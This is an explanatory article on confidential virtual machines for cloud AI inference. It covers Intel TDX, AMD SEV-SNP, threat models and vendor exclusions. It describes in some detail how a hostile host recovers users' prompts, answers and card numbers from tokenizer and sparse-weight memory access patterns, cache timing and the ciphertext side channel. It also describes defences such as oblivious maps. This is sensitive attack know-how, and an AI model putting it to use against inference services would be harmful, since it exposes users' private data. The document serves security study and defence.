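# Confidential computing for cloud AI inference and its limits against side channels and privileged insiders

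## What a confidential virtual machine protects, and from whom

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for keeping data secret while a processor works on it. Encryption already protects files on disks and messages crossing networks, but a program needs readable inputs to compute, and whoever controls the computer can ordinarily read them too. Confidential computing closes all or most of that gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose memory and state no outside software, including the operating system, can read directly.

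Confidential inference means running an AI model so that prompts, outputs and sometimes the model's weights (its learned numbers) are readable only inside protected machines that can prove what software they run. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The user wants to keep prompts and outputs private, the model's owner wants nobody to copy the weights, and the cloud provider wants to assure both that it has no access to the prompts, outputs or weights.

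*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one of the leaks that remain, reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google are all putting such systems into production. Meta uses its version for features such as summaries of WhatsApp messages. Adoption elsewhere is more tentative. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing for some purpose, but only 18% had it in production. The same paper estimates that purely cryptographic alternatives, which compute on data that stays encrypted or split among several parties, are two to four orders of magnitude slower. That is too slow for a chatbot, so hardware is the remaining option.

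### The path of a prompt

When someone types a question into a chat application on an ordinary cloud service, the application encrypts the question and sends it to the service's gateway, where the encrypted connection ends. The gateway's front-end servers decrypt the request so that they can check the user's account, spread the load and count usage for billing. Anyone who administers the gateway can therefore read the request.

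The gateway passes the question to a server in a data centre, which probably runs several customers' virtual machines at once. The host is the physical server's firmware, operating system and hypervisor. The hypervisor is the program that creates the virtual machines and divides processor time and memory among them. The guest is the operating system and applications inside one virtual machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that in conventional virtualization the hypervisor can read and write all of a guest's memory and registers. Both the people who run the guest and the people who run the host can therefore read the question once it reaches the guest.

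Inside the guest, the CPU first runs a tokenizer, which cuts the text into fragments and uses lookup tables to turn them into numbers called token IDs. The guest sends these over the server's internal PCIe connection to a GPU, whose memory holds the weights and the intermediate results of the computation. The GPU produces new token IDs, the CPU turns them back into text, and the reply leaves through the gateway. The conversation has therefore been readable at the gateway, in the guest's memory, on the way to the GPU and in the GPU itself, as well as in any logs that the application keeps.

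A confidential service has to protect each of these places separately. For the gateway, Microsoft has the client encrypt the prompt all the way to the TEE. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) describes a design in which the servers that handle load balancing, authentication and billing carry only encrypted prompts and completions. The confidential virtual machine and a matching mode in the GPU protect the rest of the path.

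### How TDX and SEV-SNP isolate memory

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Two technologies matter most for cloud inference. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP, short for Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging. Intel's older SGX shielded selected parts of an application, which kept the protected code small but required developers to split their programs. A CVM can run an ordinary operating system and a complete inference service, but this puts more code inside the protected boundary.

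Both technologies start by encrypting each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. On an AMD chip, a small independent processor called the AMD Secure Processor generates the key and loads it into the memory controller through an interface that the hypervisor cannot use. The controller encrypts data when writing to the memory modules and decrypts them when reading them back. The data are unencrypted in the chip's registers and caches. AMD's server chips use 128-bit or 256-bit AES keys, depending on the generation, and Intel describes 128-bit ones.

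TDX and SEV-SNP respond differently when the host tries to read a guest's memory. TDX returns a fixed pattern, according to Intel's white paper introducing the technology. SEV-SNP returns the ciphertext, unless the platform has a newer feature called ciphertext hiding and the operator has switched it on. The same data written again to the same address encrypts to the same bytes, so a host that watches the ciphertext can tell when an earlier value recurs. This leak is called the ciphertext side channel.

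Encryption alone also doesn't stop the host from rearranging pages it cannot read. Every memory access in a virtual machine goes through two translations. The guest's page tables translate a program's address into a "guest physical" address, and a second set of tables, which the host controls, translates that into a location in physical memory. A hostile host could use the second translation to substitute an old copy of a page or to point two guest addresses at the same page, and the guest would keep running with stale or corrupted data.

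SEV-SNP counters this with a Reverse Map Table. For every 4-kilobyte page of memory the table holds an entry that names the page's owner and the guest address at which the page must appear. Asad and colleagues trace an attack through it:

1. The guest has stored a secret at address A, and the host wants the guest to find something else there.
2. The host assigns a fresh page to the guest at address A and changes its translation tables to point to it. The assignment instruction always clears a "validated" flag in the new page's entry.
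3. The guest reads address A. The processor finds the flag cleared and raises an exception instead of completing the read.
4. Only the guest can set the flag, and it had already done so once for address A. A second request can only mean that the host has swapped the page, and the guest should shut down.

The resulting guarantee is that a guest able to read a private page "must always read the value it last wrote" (AMD, 2020). This depends on the guest kernel not validating address A a second time, which would let the host switch between the two pages at will.

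TDX achieves much the same result with an Intel-signed program, the TDX module, which runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter and manages the translation tables for private memory. The hypervisor can add or remove a page only through the module, which prevents a page from being mapped into two guests or at two addresses.

The client also needs to know what software is running inside the protected guest. The host supplies the firmware, kernel and start-up options when it launches the guest, and could supply altered versions. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of what the host loaded. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of these measurements, and the client, or a verifier acting for it, compares them with the expected values before sending any data. The signature depends on secrets that the vendor built into the chip. Google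 Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* uses the term root of trust for a component of this kind, from which the rest of the chain gets its credibility. A measurement only identifies what was loaded, so if the image contains a back door, the hardware will still measure and sign it.

A CVM alone would leave the prompt exposed once it left for the GPU, so NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode. The GPU gives each virtual machine isolated memory, produces its own attestation and exchanges encrypted data with the CVM. A program in the CVM decrypts the prompt, tokenizes it and encrypts it again for the GPU to decrypt. Lee and colleagues treat the GPU's high-bandwidth memory as trusted because it is in the same package as the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an accelerator used this way must also turn off its debugging and measuring features, since a memory dump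 would expose the data being protected.

### Five adversaries

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the security guarantees to hold. For an ordinary virtual machine, it includes the entire host. For a confidential virtual machine (CVM), it shrinks to the processor, the vendor's firmware, whatever runs in the guest and, for inference, the GPU, though how much this helps depends on the attacker.

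| Adversary | Starting position | What it could want | What the CVM does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | A virtual machine on the same server | A neighbour's prompts and outputs, or its weights | Separate keys and page ownership block direct access |
| An administrator of the host | Full control of the hypervisor | Prompts, outputs, another company's weights | Blocks direct reading, leaves control of resources |
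| A technician with physical access | Memory modules, buses, the running server | The same, and the keys that sign attestations | Protects removed memory modules; little against live tampering |
| The inference company's own staff | Control over the software in the guest | Users' prompts and outputs; weights they have no permission to take | Nothing, unless outsiders can check what the guest runs |
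| The hardware vendor | Chip design, firmware, root keys | In principle anything the chip handles | Nothing |

Most of these people are privileged insiders, meaning anyone with administrative or physical access, including an outside attacker who has obtained it. Another tenant starts with neither kind of access, but a tenant that breaks out of its own virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor has the same powers as a host administrator, and the CVM defends against both in the same way.

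Engineers designed these systems to protect against the host's administrator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers, among other threats, a host administrator reading guest memory and an attacker copying unencrypted weights from a disk. The company that owns a model often runs it on another company's servers, and anyone who steals the weights has a copy of its product. Theft may do more harm if the model has dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing at its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand theft by state-sponsored groups and the most capable states.

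Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's threat model (the list of attackers and attacks that a design is supposed to withstand) has the customer distrust the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trust it not to tamper with the running hardware. This combination is odd because a technician with physical access often works for the same company as the host's administrator. Whether it is sensible depends on how well the company separates the people who administer the host from those who can physically reach it.

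Memory encryption does not protect users from the inference company's own staff, because the staff write the software that runs inside the boundary. NVIDIA's protection excludes a malicious guest image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code and an application that logs what users send. Only attestation can help against these insiders, and only if users or auditors can find out what the measured software does with a prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that without such a check, users have to trust the model's owner completely.

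Customers who use a confidential virtual machine must still trust the hardware vendor, and they concentrate in that one company the trust they used to spread over many. The vendor is a smaller target than a whole cloud, but still a substantial one. Version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel. Even if the vendor isn't malicious, a flaw in its firmware gives an attacker some of the vendor's power.

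### What the host still controls

Taking the host out of the TCB prevents it from reading the guest's memory directly. On a shared server, however, the hypervisor still decides when the guest runs, which pages of physical memory it gets and how its network packets enter and leave. Intel says the hypervisor "continues to be the resource manager". Most attacks on confidential inference by a host administrator exploit this remaining control.

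The host still controls scheduling, so it can pause or interrupt the guest when it chooses and measure how long the guest takes between events.

SEV-SNP and TDX stop the host from substituting a page of the guest's memory unnoticed, but the host can still remove a page from the memory mapping. When the guest next needs that page, the processor halts it and returns control to the hypervisor to restore the page. This reveals the page's address to the host, but not its contents. By doing this repeatedly, the host can record which addresses a program uses and, if those addresses depend on the data, infer something about the data. This is an example of a side channel, which is any indirect trace, such as timing or memory accesses, from which an observer can infer secrets.

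The host also handles the guest's input and output. A guest reaches the network and the disk mainly through shared pages that its private key does not protect, so it has to encrypt its traffic itself, and the host can still observe the timing and length of messages. The host can also send the guest harmful input. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a Linux kernel document by Reshetova and Bilbao, lists malformed messages aimed at bugs in the guest's drivers, a false time of day and tampered input to the guest's random number generator. Kernel developers wrote much of the driver code when they mostly assumed that they could trust the machine underneath Linux.

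### What the vendors exclude

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude availability from their guarantees. The host can refuse to run a guest or cut off its network, and no chip can prevent that while the host's operator controls the power supply. This exclusion matters little for confidentiality, because switching off a server does not reveal its prompts.

Physical attack is a more serious omission. In its 2020 white paper, AMD claims protection against cold-boot attacks, in which someone analyses memory modules offline. It puts attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, describing them as very complex and demanding in access and resources. In 2025 researchers mounted such an attack on server-grade DDR5 memory with an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and memory module and records or alters the signals. AMD's bulletin on the research, *Compromising Trusted Execution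 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), repeats that physical attacks are out of scope and announces no mitigation.

Intel's position has been less consistent. In its TDX white paper, Intel says the technology helps defend against "limited forms" of physical attack, including capturing, modifying and aliasing memory contents on the live interface, and clearly excludes only replay. Yet in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the same DDR5 research, Intel refers to a standing exclusion for attacks that read ciphertext through an interposer. A customer who had relied on the white paper could fairly have expected more protection. Intel (2025) also advises anyone relying on these machines to understand how well the platform's owner protects them physically. In practice, then, the defence against a technician with physical access is the data centre's locks and procedures. A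 standard CVM does not by itself satisfy RAND's conditions for the most sensitive weights, because those conditions include protection against physical attack.

The third exclusion, microarchitectural side channels, is the most relevant to the host's administrator, because exploiting one can require only software. These channels arise because guest and host share parts of the processor, especially caches, and one party's activity changes what the other can measure. According to the 2020 white paper, SEV-SNP does not specifically prevent them in hardware, and programmers are responsible for writing sensitive code in a way that resists them. The Google review of TDX also excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns, though it described them as a known risk.

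Both vendors kept this position in 2026, when a team from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published TDXRay, an attack that tracks a TDX guest's memory accesses from the host. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice, attributes the leak to "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and points to countermeasures in the guest's software. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and recommends that developers avoid secret-dependent memory accesses. AMD has narrowed the exclusion somewhat in hardware. Its Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor and prevent the hypervisor from monitoring a guest through performance counters. However, AMD's *SNPeek*, a bulletin on a similar toolkit for its own chips, still excludes side channels under a malicious hypervisor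 from the threat model.

The advice is sound for cryptographic code, whose developers have followed it for years, but it fits language models less well. AMD originally argued that the monitoring of access patterns was tolerable because they mainly reveal which program a guest is running, whereas the valuable secret is usually the data. That argument fails for a tokenizer, because its access patterns reveal the data too. The program is not secret, its tables stay at fixed addresses while the service is running, and the user's text determines which entries it reads, so the sequence of addresses reveals nearly all of the prompt. Lee and colleagues report that TDXRay rebuilt prompts from these addresses with over 90% similarity to the originals, while every page of the guest's private memory stayed encrypted.

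## How a hostile host infers prompts from memory access patterns

Researchers have used records of a guest's memory accesses to reconstruct the prompts that users sent to a language model, and in one case the model's answers as well.

### Pages and cache lines

In a controlled-channel attack, which researchers first demonstrated against Intel's SGX in 2015, the host blocks pages of the guest's memory and records the resulting faults. After each fault, the host restores the page, blocks the one it restored before, and resumes the guest. This gives the host an ordered list of the pages the guest moves through. The host does not have to guess, because the guest cannot use a blocked page without stopping. But the list identifies only 4-kilobyte pages, each of which can hold dozens of entries from a lookup table.

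Cache attacks reveal memory accesses in finer detail than page faults do. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data in 64-byte lines, so one page spans 64 lines. In a common version called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of a shared cache with its own data, waits for the guest to run, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that something pushed the attacker's data out, though not necessarily the access the attacker cares about, because many addresses compete for the same place in the cache. The host can combine the two techniques, using page faults to learn when the guest reached a page and the cache to learn which 64 bytes it used.

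Intel designed TDX to make it harder for a hostile host to withdraw memory pages and single-step the guest. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can withdraw a page at any time, whereas on TDX it has to go through the TDX module. Intel also added a defence against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the guest after every instruction to observe the program one step at a time. If the module detected suspiciously frequent interruptions, it let the guest run a random number of further instructions before the host regained control.

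In *TDXdown* (2024), Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth got around this defence by lowering the processor's clock frequency so that the module's timing check no longer recognised a single step. Intel's security notice *TDXDown* (2024) accepts that the technique defeats the feature's purpose. Intel fixed the flaw in version 1.5.06 of the module but left a second weakness to application developers, according to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*. The fixed module counted instructions instead of measuring time. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then revived single-stepping with over 99.99% accuracy by working out the module's supposedly random choices from their own virtual machine.

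Single-stepping is too slow to be the main danger to prompts. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) did not use it in TDXRay, although a flaw had made it possible again. They report that each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour. They also expected Intel to fix the flaw.

### The four signals of TDXRay

TDXRay's threat model gives the attacker full control of the hypervisor and every interface that TDX offers it, but no physical access and no help from inside the guest. The attacker doesn't exploit faulty hardware either. Hornetz and colleagues found four signals that remain available under these rules:

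- SEPTrace is a controlled-channel attack that goes through the TDX module. The module lets the hypervisor block and unblock pages, because the hypervisor needs to do so when it moves memory or migrates a guest to another server. A hostile hypervisor can use the same commands to record page accesses.
- Load+Probe relies on timing. The host gets only a fixed pattern when it tries to read private memory, but the attempt takes about 350 clock cycles if the guest has not touched the line, and noticeably longer if the guest has. A line that the guest has written takes longer still. The host can do this from any core, and activity on other lines doesn't disturb the result.
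- TSX-Probe uses an Intel feature that groups memory operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the guest has the relevant line in the core's innermost cache, the host's group fails. This gives a yes-or-no answer without a timer.
- MWAIT-Probe uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until something touches a chosen memory location. It turns out to work on a guest's private memory too.

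In a review of TDX, Google (2023) listed blocked pages and the sleep instruction as possible ways to observe a guest, but its reviewers had no TDX hardware to test them on. Hornetz and colleagues tested them on three successive generations of server processors, the Xeon Silver 4510, the Xeon Gold 6526Y and the Xeon 6736P, and found that all three leaked information.

To compare the signals, they attacked an old implementation of the AES cipher that looks up values in a table at positions that depend on the key. The OpenSSL cryptographic library disables this implementation by default, but researchers still use it as a standard test. The attacker submits chosen plaintexts and watches which part of the table the cipher reads.

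| Signal | Encryptions watched per plaintext value | Success rate over 1,000 runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load+Probe with a timer | 2,000 | 99.4% | 1.84 s |
| Load+Probe with a performance counter | 100 | 100% | 170 ms |
| TSX-Probe | 100 | 100% | 89 ms |
| MWAIT-Probe | 5,000 | 97.7% | 239 ms |

The TDXRay website describes these runs as recovering the secret key, which overstates the result. The table's 256 entries fill 16 cache lines, so knowing the accessed line narrows the entry to 16 candidates and reveals half the bits of one key byte. The benchmark shows how clean the signals are, but recovering a full key would take more work.

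### Why a tokenizer leaks

A tokenizer has to find each fragment of text in its vocabulary, which for Meta's Llama 3.2 contains 128,256 tokens. Searching the whole list every time would be slow, so programs commonly use a hash map. The program computes a number from the fragment and uses it to select a bucket, which is a short chain of entries. It then follows the chain until it finds the fragment. The program therefore reads different places in memory for different fragments.

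Take a toy vocabulary of nine words in three buckets, and the prompt "my doctor suspects early dementia". Each entry sits on a numbered page and cache line:

| Bucket | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the (page 1, line 10) | my (page 5, line 22) | early (page 3, line 7) |
| 2 | doctor (page 2, line 31) | dementia (page 6, line 12) | lease (page 4, line 50) |
| 3 | boat (page 3, line 40) | rain (page 6, line 12) | suspects (page 4, line 9) |

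Suppose the program also touches a page M after every lookup, so that the host can tell where one word ends and the next begins. To find "my", the program passes "the" on page 1 and stops on page 5. For the whole prompt the host records

1, 5, M, 2, M, 3, 6, 4, M, 1, 5, 3, M, 2, 6, M.

The last page before each M holds the word. Page 5 contains only "my" and page 2 only "doctor". Page 4 contains both "suspects" and "lease", but the cache shows that the program read line 9, so the word is "suspects". Similarly, line 7 of page 3 gives "early". The final word could be "dementia" or "rain", which share a line, but the host can tell them apart because the program came through page 2, where only the second bucket starts. The host now has all five words in order.

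The host can work out such a table in advance because the vocabulary, the hash function and the program are usually public. But it does not know where the guest's operating system has put each page. Hornetz and colleagues located the pages by sending the service their own prompts and watching which pages it accessed. Llama 3.2's vocabulary occupied 2,175 pages, and locating them took about 4,000 prompts and six hours, during which the service ran roughly ten times slower than normal. The researchers describe ways to group the tests that would cut the prompts needed to about 120. The attacker can use the resulting map to read any number of prompts until the process restarts.

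The tokenizer in llama.cpp, the open-source inference engine under attack, tries many overlapping fragments before it settles on the final tokens, and some of these fragments are not in the vocabulary. The recovered text therefore contains the prompt mixed with many extra fragments. Hornetz and colleagues used GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, to pick out the prompt.

### How well the attack worked

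They tested 500 single-sentence questions from a public dataset, with the pages already located, and let the service process each question only once. Their score compares the original text P with the recovered text P′:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance between P and P′) / (length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the number of single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If a 40-character question comes back at the same length with three wrong letters, the score is 92.5%.

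The attack scored an average of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. It recovered 287 of the 500 questions exactly for Llama and 316 for Gemma, but scored below 50% on 26 questions for Llama and 14 for Gemma. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

A second test is closer to what an attacker might want. The researchers generated 500 fictitious customer profiles and counted a secret as stolen only if it appeared word for word in the raw output, without cleanup by a language model. They obtained complete credit card details (number, expiry date and security code) in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma, and US Social Security numbers in 90.8% and 99.8%, respectively.

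This attack works only if the tokenizer runs on the CPU and looks words up in a way that depends on the text. The attacker must also know the vocabulary, though not the model's weights, and be able to send prompts to the same running service to map it. The published attack would not work against a company that built a secret vocabulary from scratch, but most custom models start from public ones and keep their vocabularies.

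Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would work just as well with the model on a GPU, since tokenization normally stays on the CPU. The argument is persuasive because the lookups do not depend on what happens after tokenization. However, they ran the whole model on the CPU, in a single-core guest, and did not test the attack with a GPU. They also expect answers to leak when the program turns token IDs back into text, but did not test this.

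### Tokenizing without a trace

Intel and AMD leave it to software developers to prevent such leaks. The appropriate tool for a tokenizer is a data-oblivious map, a lookup structure whose memory accesses look the same whatever the user has typed. The simplest version reads every entry on every lookup and keeps only the one that matches. More efficient designs use oblivious RAM, which keeps moving entries around so that the addresses a program accesses reveal nothing about which entry it looked up.

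Hornetz and colleagues stored the whole Llama 3.2 vocabulary in an existing oblivious map and compared it with an ordinary hash map from the C++ standard library. Lookups in the oblivious map were 53 to 369 times slower, but they still took only microseconds per token because ordinary lookups are so fast. For a thousand-token prompt, this would add milliseconds, far less than the time needed to generate the answer.

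The map requires entries of a fixed size, and a few of Llama's tokens are as long as 128 bytes. Limiting entries to 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, but these account for only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. An 8-byte limit would exclude about 10% of the tokens in the sample.

These measurements come from a lookup benchmark on a desktop processor, and a complete service in a confidential virtual machine might behave differently. The delay would also be greater for very long prompts. Even so, it looks small enough that a provider handling sensitive prompts would need a good reason not to accept it. Keeping the hash function random and secret would add less overhead and stop the attacker from computing the table in advance, but an attacker who can send test prompts might still recover it.

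### Leaks from skipped weights

A provider that repaired its tokenizer could still leak prompts through the model itself. Language models usually read all their weights for every token, so the sequence of addresses doesn't reveal the text. Some serving programs skip some of the weights to save time. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked one of these programs, PowerInfer, running inside a TDX guest.

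Many of a model's artificial neurons output zero for any given token. Multiplying a weight by zero contributes nothing, so the PowerInfer program doesn't read the weights of inactive neurons. In Llama-2-7b, each neuron's weights take up 8 kilobytes, or two whole memory pages. If the host blocks one of those pages and sees a fault, the neuron was active.

The host thus obtains a pattern of active and inactive neurons for each token. To turn the pattern back into text, Jo and colleagues ran their own copy of the model. At each position they ranked the vocabulary by how likely each token was to follow the text recovered so far, and took the first token that would have produced the observed pattern.

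They needed to watch only 100 neurons in the model's first layer, chosen because their activity best distinguishes tokens. Across five models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters and five sets of prompts, they recovered both prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures how many short sequences of tokens two texts share, and identical texts score 1. Watching these neurons slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%, whereas watching the whole layer would have slowed it by 33% to 114%.

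A reconstruction can score high and still contain an important error. One example, recovered from only 40 neurons, was correct except that "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001". The method tries likely words first, so its mistakes tend to look plausible and would be hard for an eavesdropper to spot.

Jo and colleagues need the weights of the underlying model, but they need no access to the service and send no test prompts. Fine-tuning the model in private gives limited protection. When the researchers added a small set of secret fine-tuned weights to each model, they still reached at least 0.98 on four of the five models by watching 200 neurons, and 0.91 on the fifth by watching 400.

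More importantly, the attack requires the CPU to run the part of the computation that skips weights. Large services generally run their models on GPUs, where the host cannot block individual pages of weights in this way. Two of the five models also originally had few inactive neurons, so the researchers set the weakest half of each layer's outputs to zero. They then considered a setup where a GPU handles the most frequently active neurons and the CPU handles the rest. Three models leaked completely with only 50 neurons observed, but the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03 because the informative neurons had moved to the GPU.

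A provider can stop the leak by switching off the optimisation, which can cut speed by up to half, or by running the entire model on GPUs. It could also shuffle the weights within an encrypted model file so the host doesn't know which page belongs to which neuron, but an attacker who can send prompts could learn a fixed arrangement over time. Oblivious RAM would also stop the leak, but it adds much more overhead for billions of weights than for a vocabulary.

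### The same signals on AMD processors

TDXRay works only on Intel chips, but the underlying signals also exist on AMD chips. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a toolkit for measuring leaks from SEV-SNP guests. It studied three privacy services instead of language models, and its results are relevant here mainly for what they show about defences.

The measure of success is the attacker's advantage over guessing. If two inputs are equally likely and the attacker picks the right one with probability p, the normalised advantage is (p − 0.5) / 0.5. An attacker who guesses at random scores 0 on average, and one who is always right scores 1.

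One of the services lets a user look up a database entry without revealing which one. Without protection, lookups of different entries produced visibly different sequences of pages and cache lines. Zhang and colleagues then tested two oblivious versions: one that scans the whole database every time, and one that uses the oblivious RAM written for the messaging app Signal. They recorded 1,500 runs of each of two request sequences that differed in a single lookup, and trained a neural network to tell the two sequences apart. From page accesses alone, the network's advantage was 0.03 for both versions, close to guessing.

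When the network was also given the changes in encrypted memory, known as the ciphertext side channel, the advantage rose to 0.80 for the full scan and 0.32 for Signal's code. Signal wrote its code for Intel's SGX, which doesn't leak in this way, so the result is not evidence against Signal's own service. It does mean that a defence proven on one processor needs to be retested on another.

The second service counts which web addresses are common among many users and adds random noise so that no individual stands out. Its program runs an extra round for each distinct address. An attacker who submitted 99 copies of one address could therefore tell every time whether the hundredth user, the target, had submitted the same address or a different one. As a defence, the researchers added a random number of dummy addresses, about 200 on average at a strict privacy setting. This hid the number of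 rounds well, but an attacker watching an earlier stage of the program could still distinguish the two cases from the memory pages it used.

In the third case, malicious code inside the guest passed data to the host at 497 kilobits per second without errors. That rate is for a covert channel, in which the program inside the guest deliberately encodes data to leak it. An honest inference service does not do this, so its data would be harder for the host to extract.

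### What would have to change in the hardware

Fixing one program leaves the others exposed, so Hornetz and colleagues also propose changes to the processor. Letting a guest refuse page blocking, at least for selected pages, would end SEPTrace. Many inference services never need to move while running, but TDX currently gives them no way to opt out of page blocking. Intel could also make the cache treat the guest's line and the host's attempt to read it as separate items, so that one no longer disturbs the other. For AMD processors, Asad and colleagues mention options for partitioning the cache between virtual machines, but these do not address page faults. None of the proposals for TDX has been built, and the reviewers who accepted the TDXRay paper noted that only the oblivious tokenizer had been tested. Apple instead attests the host's software as well, to exclude a hostile hypervisor.

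Until the hardware changes, a guest could try to detect these attacks. TDX lets a guest keep its own performance counters, so a monitor inside the guest could raise an alarm at an unusual number of page faults or cache misses. This might catch TDXRay's mapping stage, which causes a tenfold slowdown for six hours. It would be less useful after that stage, because the attacker needs to see a prompt only once and the alarm would come too late for that user. A slowdown of only 4%, as in SparSEEty, would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in load.

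### Whether production noise is a protection

Researchers carry out these attacks on machines with little noise. In the TDXRay experiments, the processors ran at fixed frequencies, and the guest had one core and handled one prompt at a time. A commercial server has many tenants and a constantly changing load, so a provider might reply that noise would hide the signals.

This reply is weak for page faults, because activity elsewhere on the server doesn't make the guest touch extra pages, and the host sees every first access to a blocked page. Noise is a more serious obstacle to cache timing, but the attacking host controls most of its sources. It can fix the processor's frequency, keep other tenants off the machine and choose when the guest runs. Zhang and colleagues reconfigured an AMD processor's shared cache to increase the timing difference from about 40 cycles to more than 700. TSX-Probe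 doesn't measure time, which is why it needed 100 encryptions in the AES test while the timing method needed 2,000.

Running on many cores does not necessarily hide a guest's activity either. Jo and colleagues attacked a guest whose 16 virtual processors worked on the same prompt in parallel. They could tell where one token ended and the next began from the points where all the processors had to wait for one another.

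Inferring prompts would be harder for the host if one guest processed several users' prompts at once. Their lookups would interleave, and a page unblocked for one user would be open to the others too, so the host would miss some accesses. The host could perhaps keep the prompts apart by running the guest's virtual processors one at a time, but this would noticeably slow the service. Neither team tested simultaneous prompts. Hornetz and colleagues used a single core, and Jo and colleagues assumed that each user had a separate virtual machine. How much of a prompt the host could recover from a busy, shared service is therefore unknown, and a provider that relies on the answer should measure it.

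An attacker who is after a particular person must find the machine that will handle that person's request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a gateway run by an independent company can prevent the operator from routing a chosen user to a compromised machine. The attacker would then have to collude with the gateway or watch every machine in the service. This protects a named target better than noise does, but it does not protect a user whose request happens to reach a watched machine, and the prompt may well contain that user's name and address.

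## How a hostile host attacks encrypted memory and the guest's integrity

An oblivious tokenizer hides which addresses a program uses but doesn't protect the encrypted data at those addresses. On most AMD servers, the host can copy this encrypted data and compare it over time. The host can also bypass the encryption by interfering with the guest's execution until the guest leaks its data.

### Why equal data encrypts to equal bytes

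Programs that encrypt messages normally add a counter or random number each time, so that the same text never produces the same ciphertext twice. Server memory encryption leaves this out, and Yuan, Liu and colleagues give two reasons in *CIPHERSTEAL*. A processor reads memory in any order, so it must be able to decrypt one block without first decrypting its neighbours. The counters would also have to be stored, and because AES works on 16-byte blocks, even an 8-byte counter per block would take up half as much memory as the data itself.

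AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors use AES in a mode known as XEX, and later generations can use its standardised successor, XTS. For a single block, both follow the same formula:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, C is the ciphertext and E is AES encryption with the guest's key. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T is the tweak, a value that the processor derives from the block's physical address and, according to *Cipherfix* (2022), a random seed generated at boot. Because every address has its own tweak, the host can't spot equal data at different addresses. But each address keeps the same tweak for as long as the guest runs.

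A toy version with 4-bit blocks shows the consequence. A program stores "yes" as 1010 and "no" as 0001. The tweak is 0110 at address A and 0011 at address B, and the cipher turns 1100 into 0111, 0111 into 1001, and 1001 into 0100.

| Write | Address | P | P ⊕ T | E(P ⊕ T) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1010 (yes) | 1100 | 0111 | 0001 |
| 2 | A | 0001 (no) | 0111 | 1001 | 1111 |
| 3 | A | 1010 (yes) | 1100 | 0111 | 0001 |
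| 4 | B | 1010 (yes) | 1001 | 0100 | 0111 |

The host sees only the addresses and the last column. Even without the key, it can tell that the first and third values at A are equal and that the second is different. If it also knows that the program always starts with "yes", it can read all three. The write to B reveals nothing, because the tweak has changed.

### From saved registers to neural networks

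The first attack of this kind targeted the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values a program is working on. Whenever a guest stops running, the processor encrypts the guest's registers and saves them at the same address each time. In *CIPHERLEAKS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used repeated ciphertexts to work out register values and break OpenSSL's RSA and ECDSA implementations. OpenSSL's developers had written that code to run the same instructions and access the same memory addresses whatever the key, which is the standard defence against side channels.

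AMD responded by mixing a random value into the registers before each save. According to the vulnerability database Vulners, the fix requires SEV-SNP on third-generation EPYC processors, so two older generations did not receive it. The fix also protected only the registers. Li, Wilke and colleagues argued in a follow-up paper, *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, that the leak extends to any page of guest memory, including the kernel's data and the working memory of ordinary programs.

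*Zebrafix* (2025) illustrates the problem using a swap controlled by a secret bit, a common building block of cryptographic code. The program always writes to both variables, either exchanging their values or writing the old ones back, so the pattern of memory accesses is the same in both cases. If the two values differ, the ciphertext changes only when the program exchanges them, which reveals the bit. AMD's and Intel's usual advice to avoid secret-dependent memory accesses therefore does not prevent this leak.

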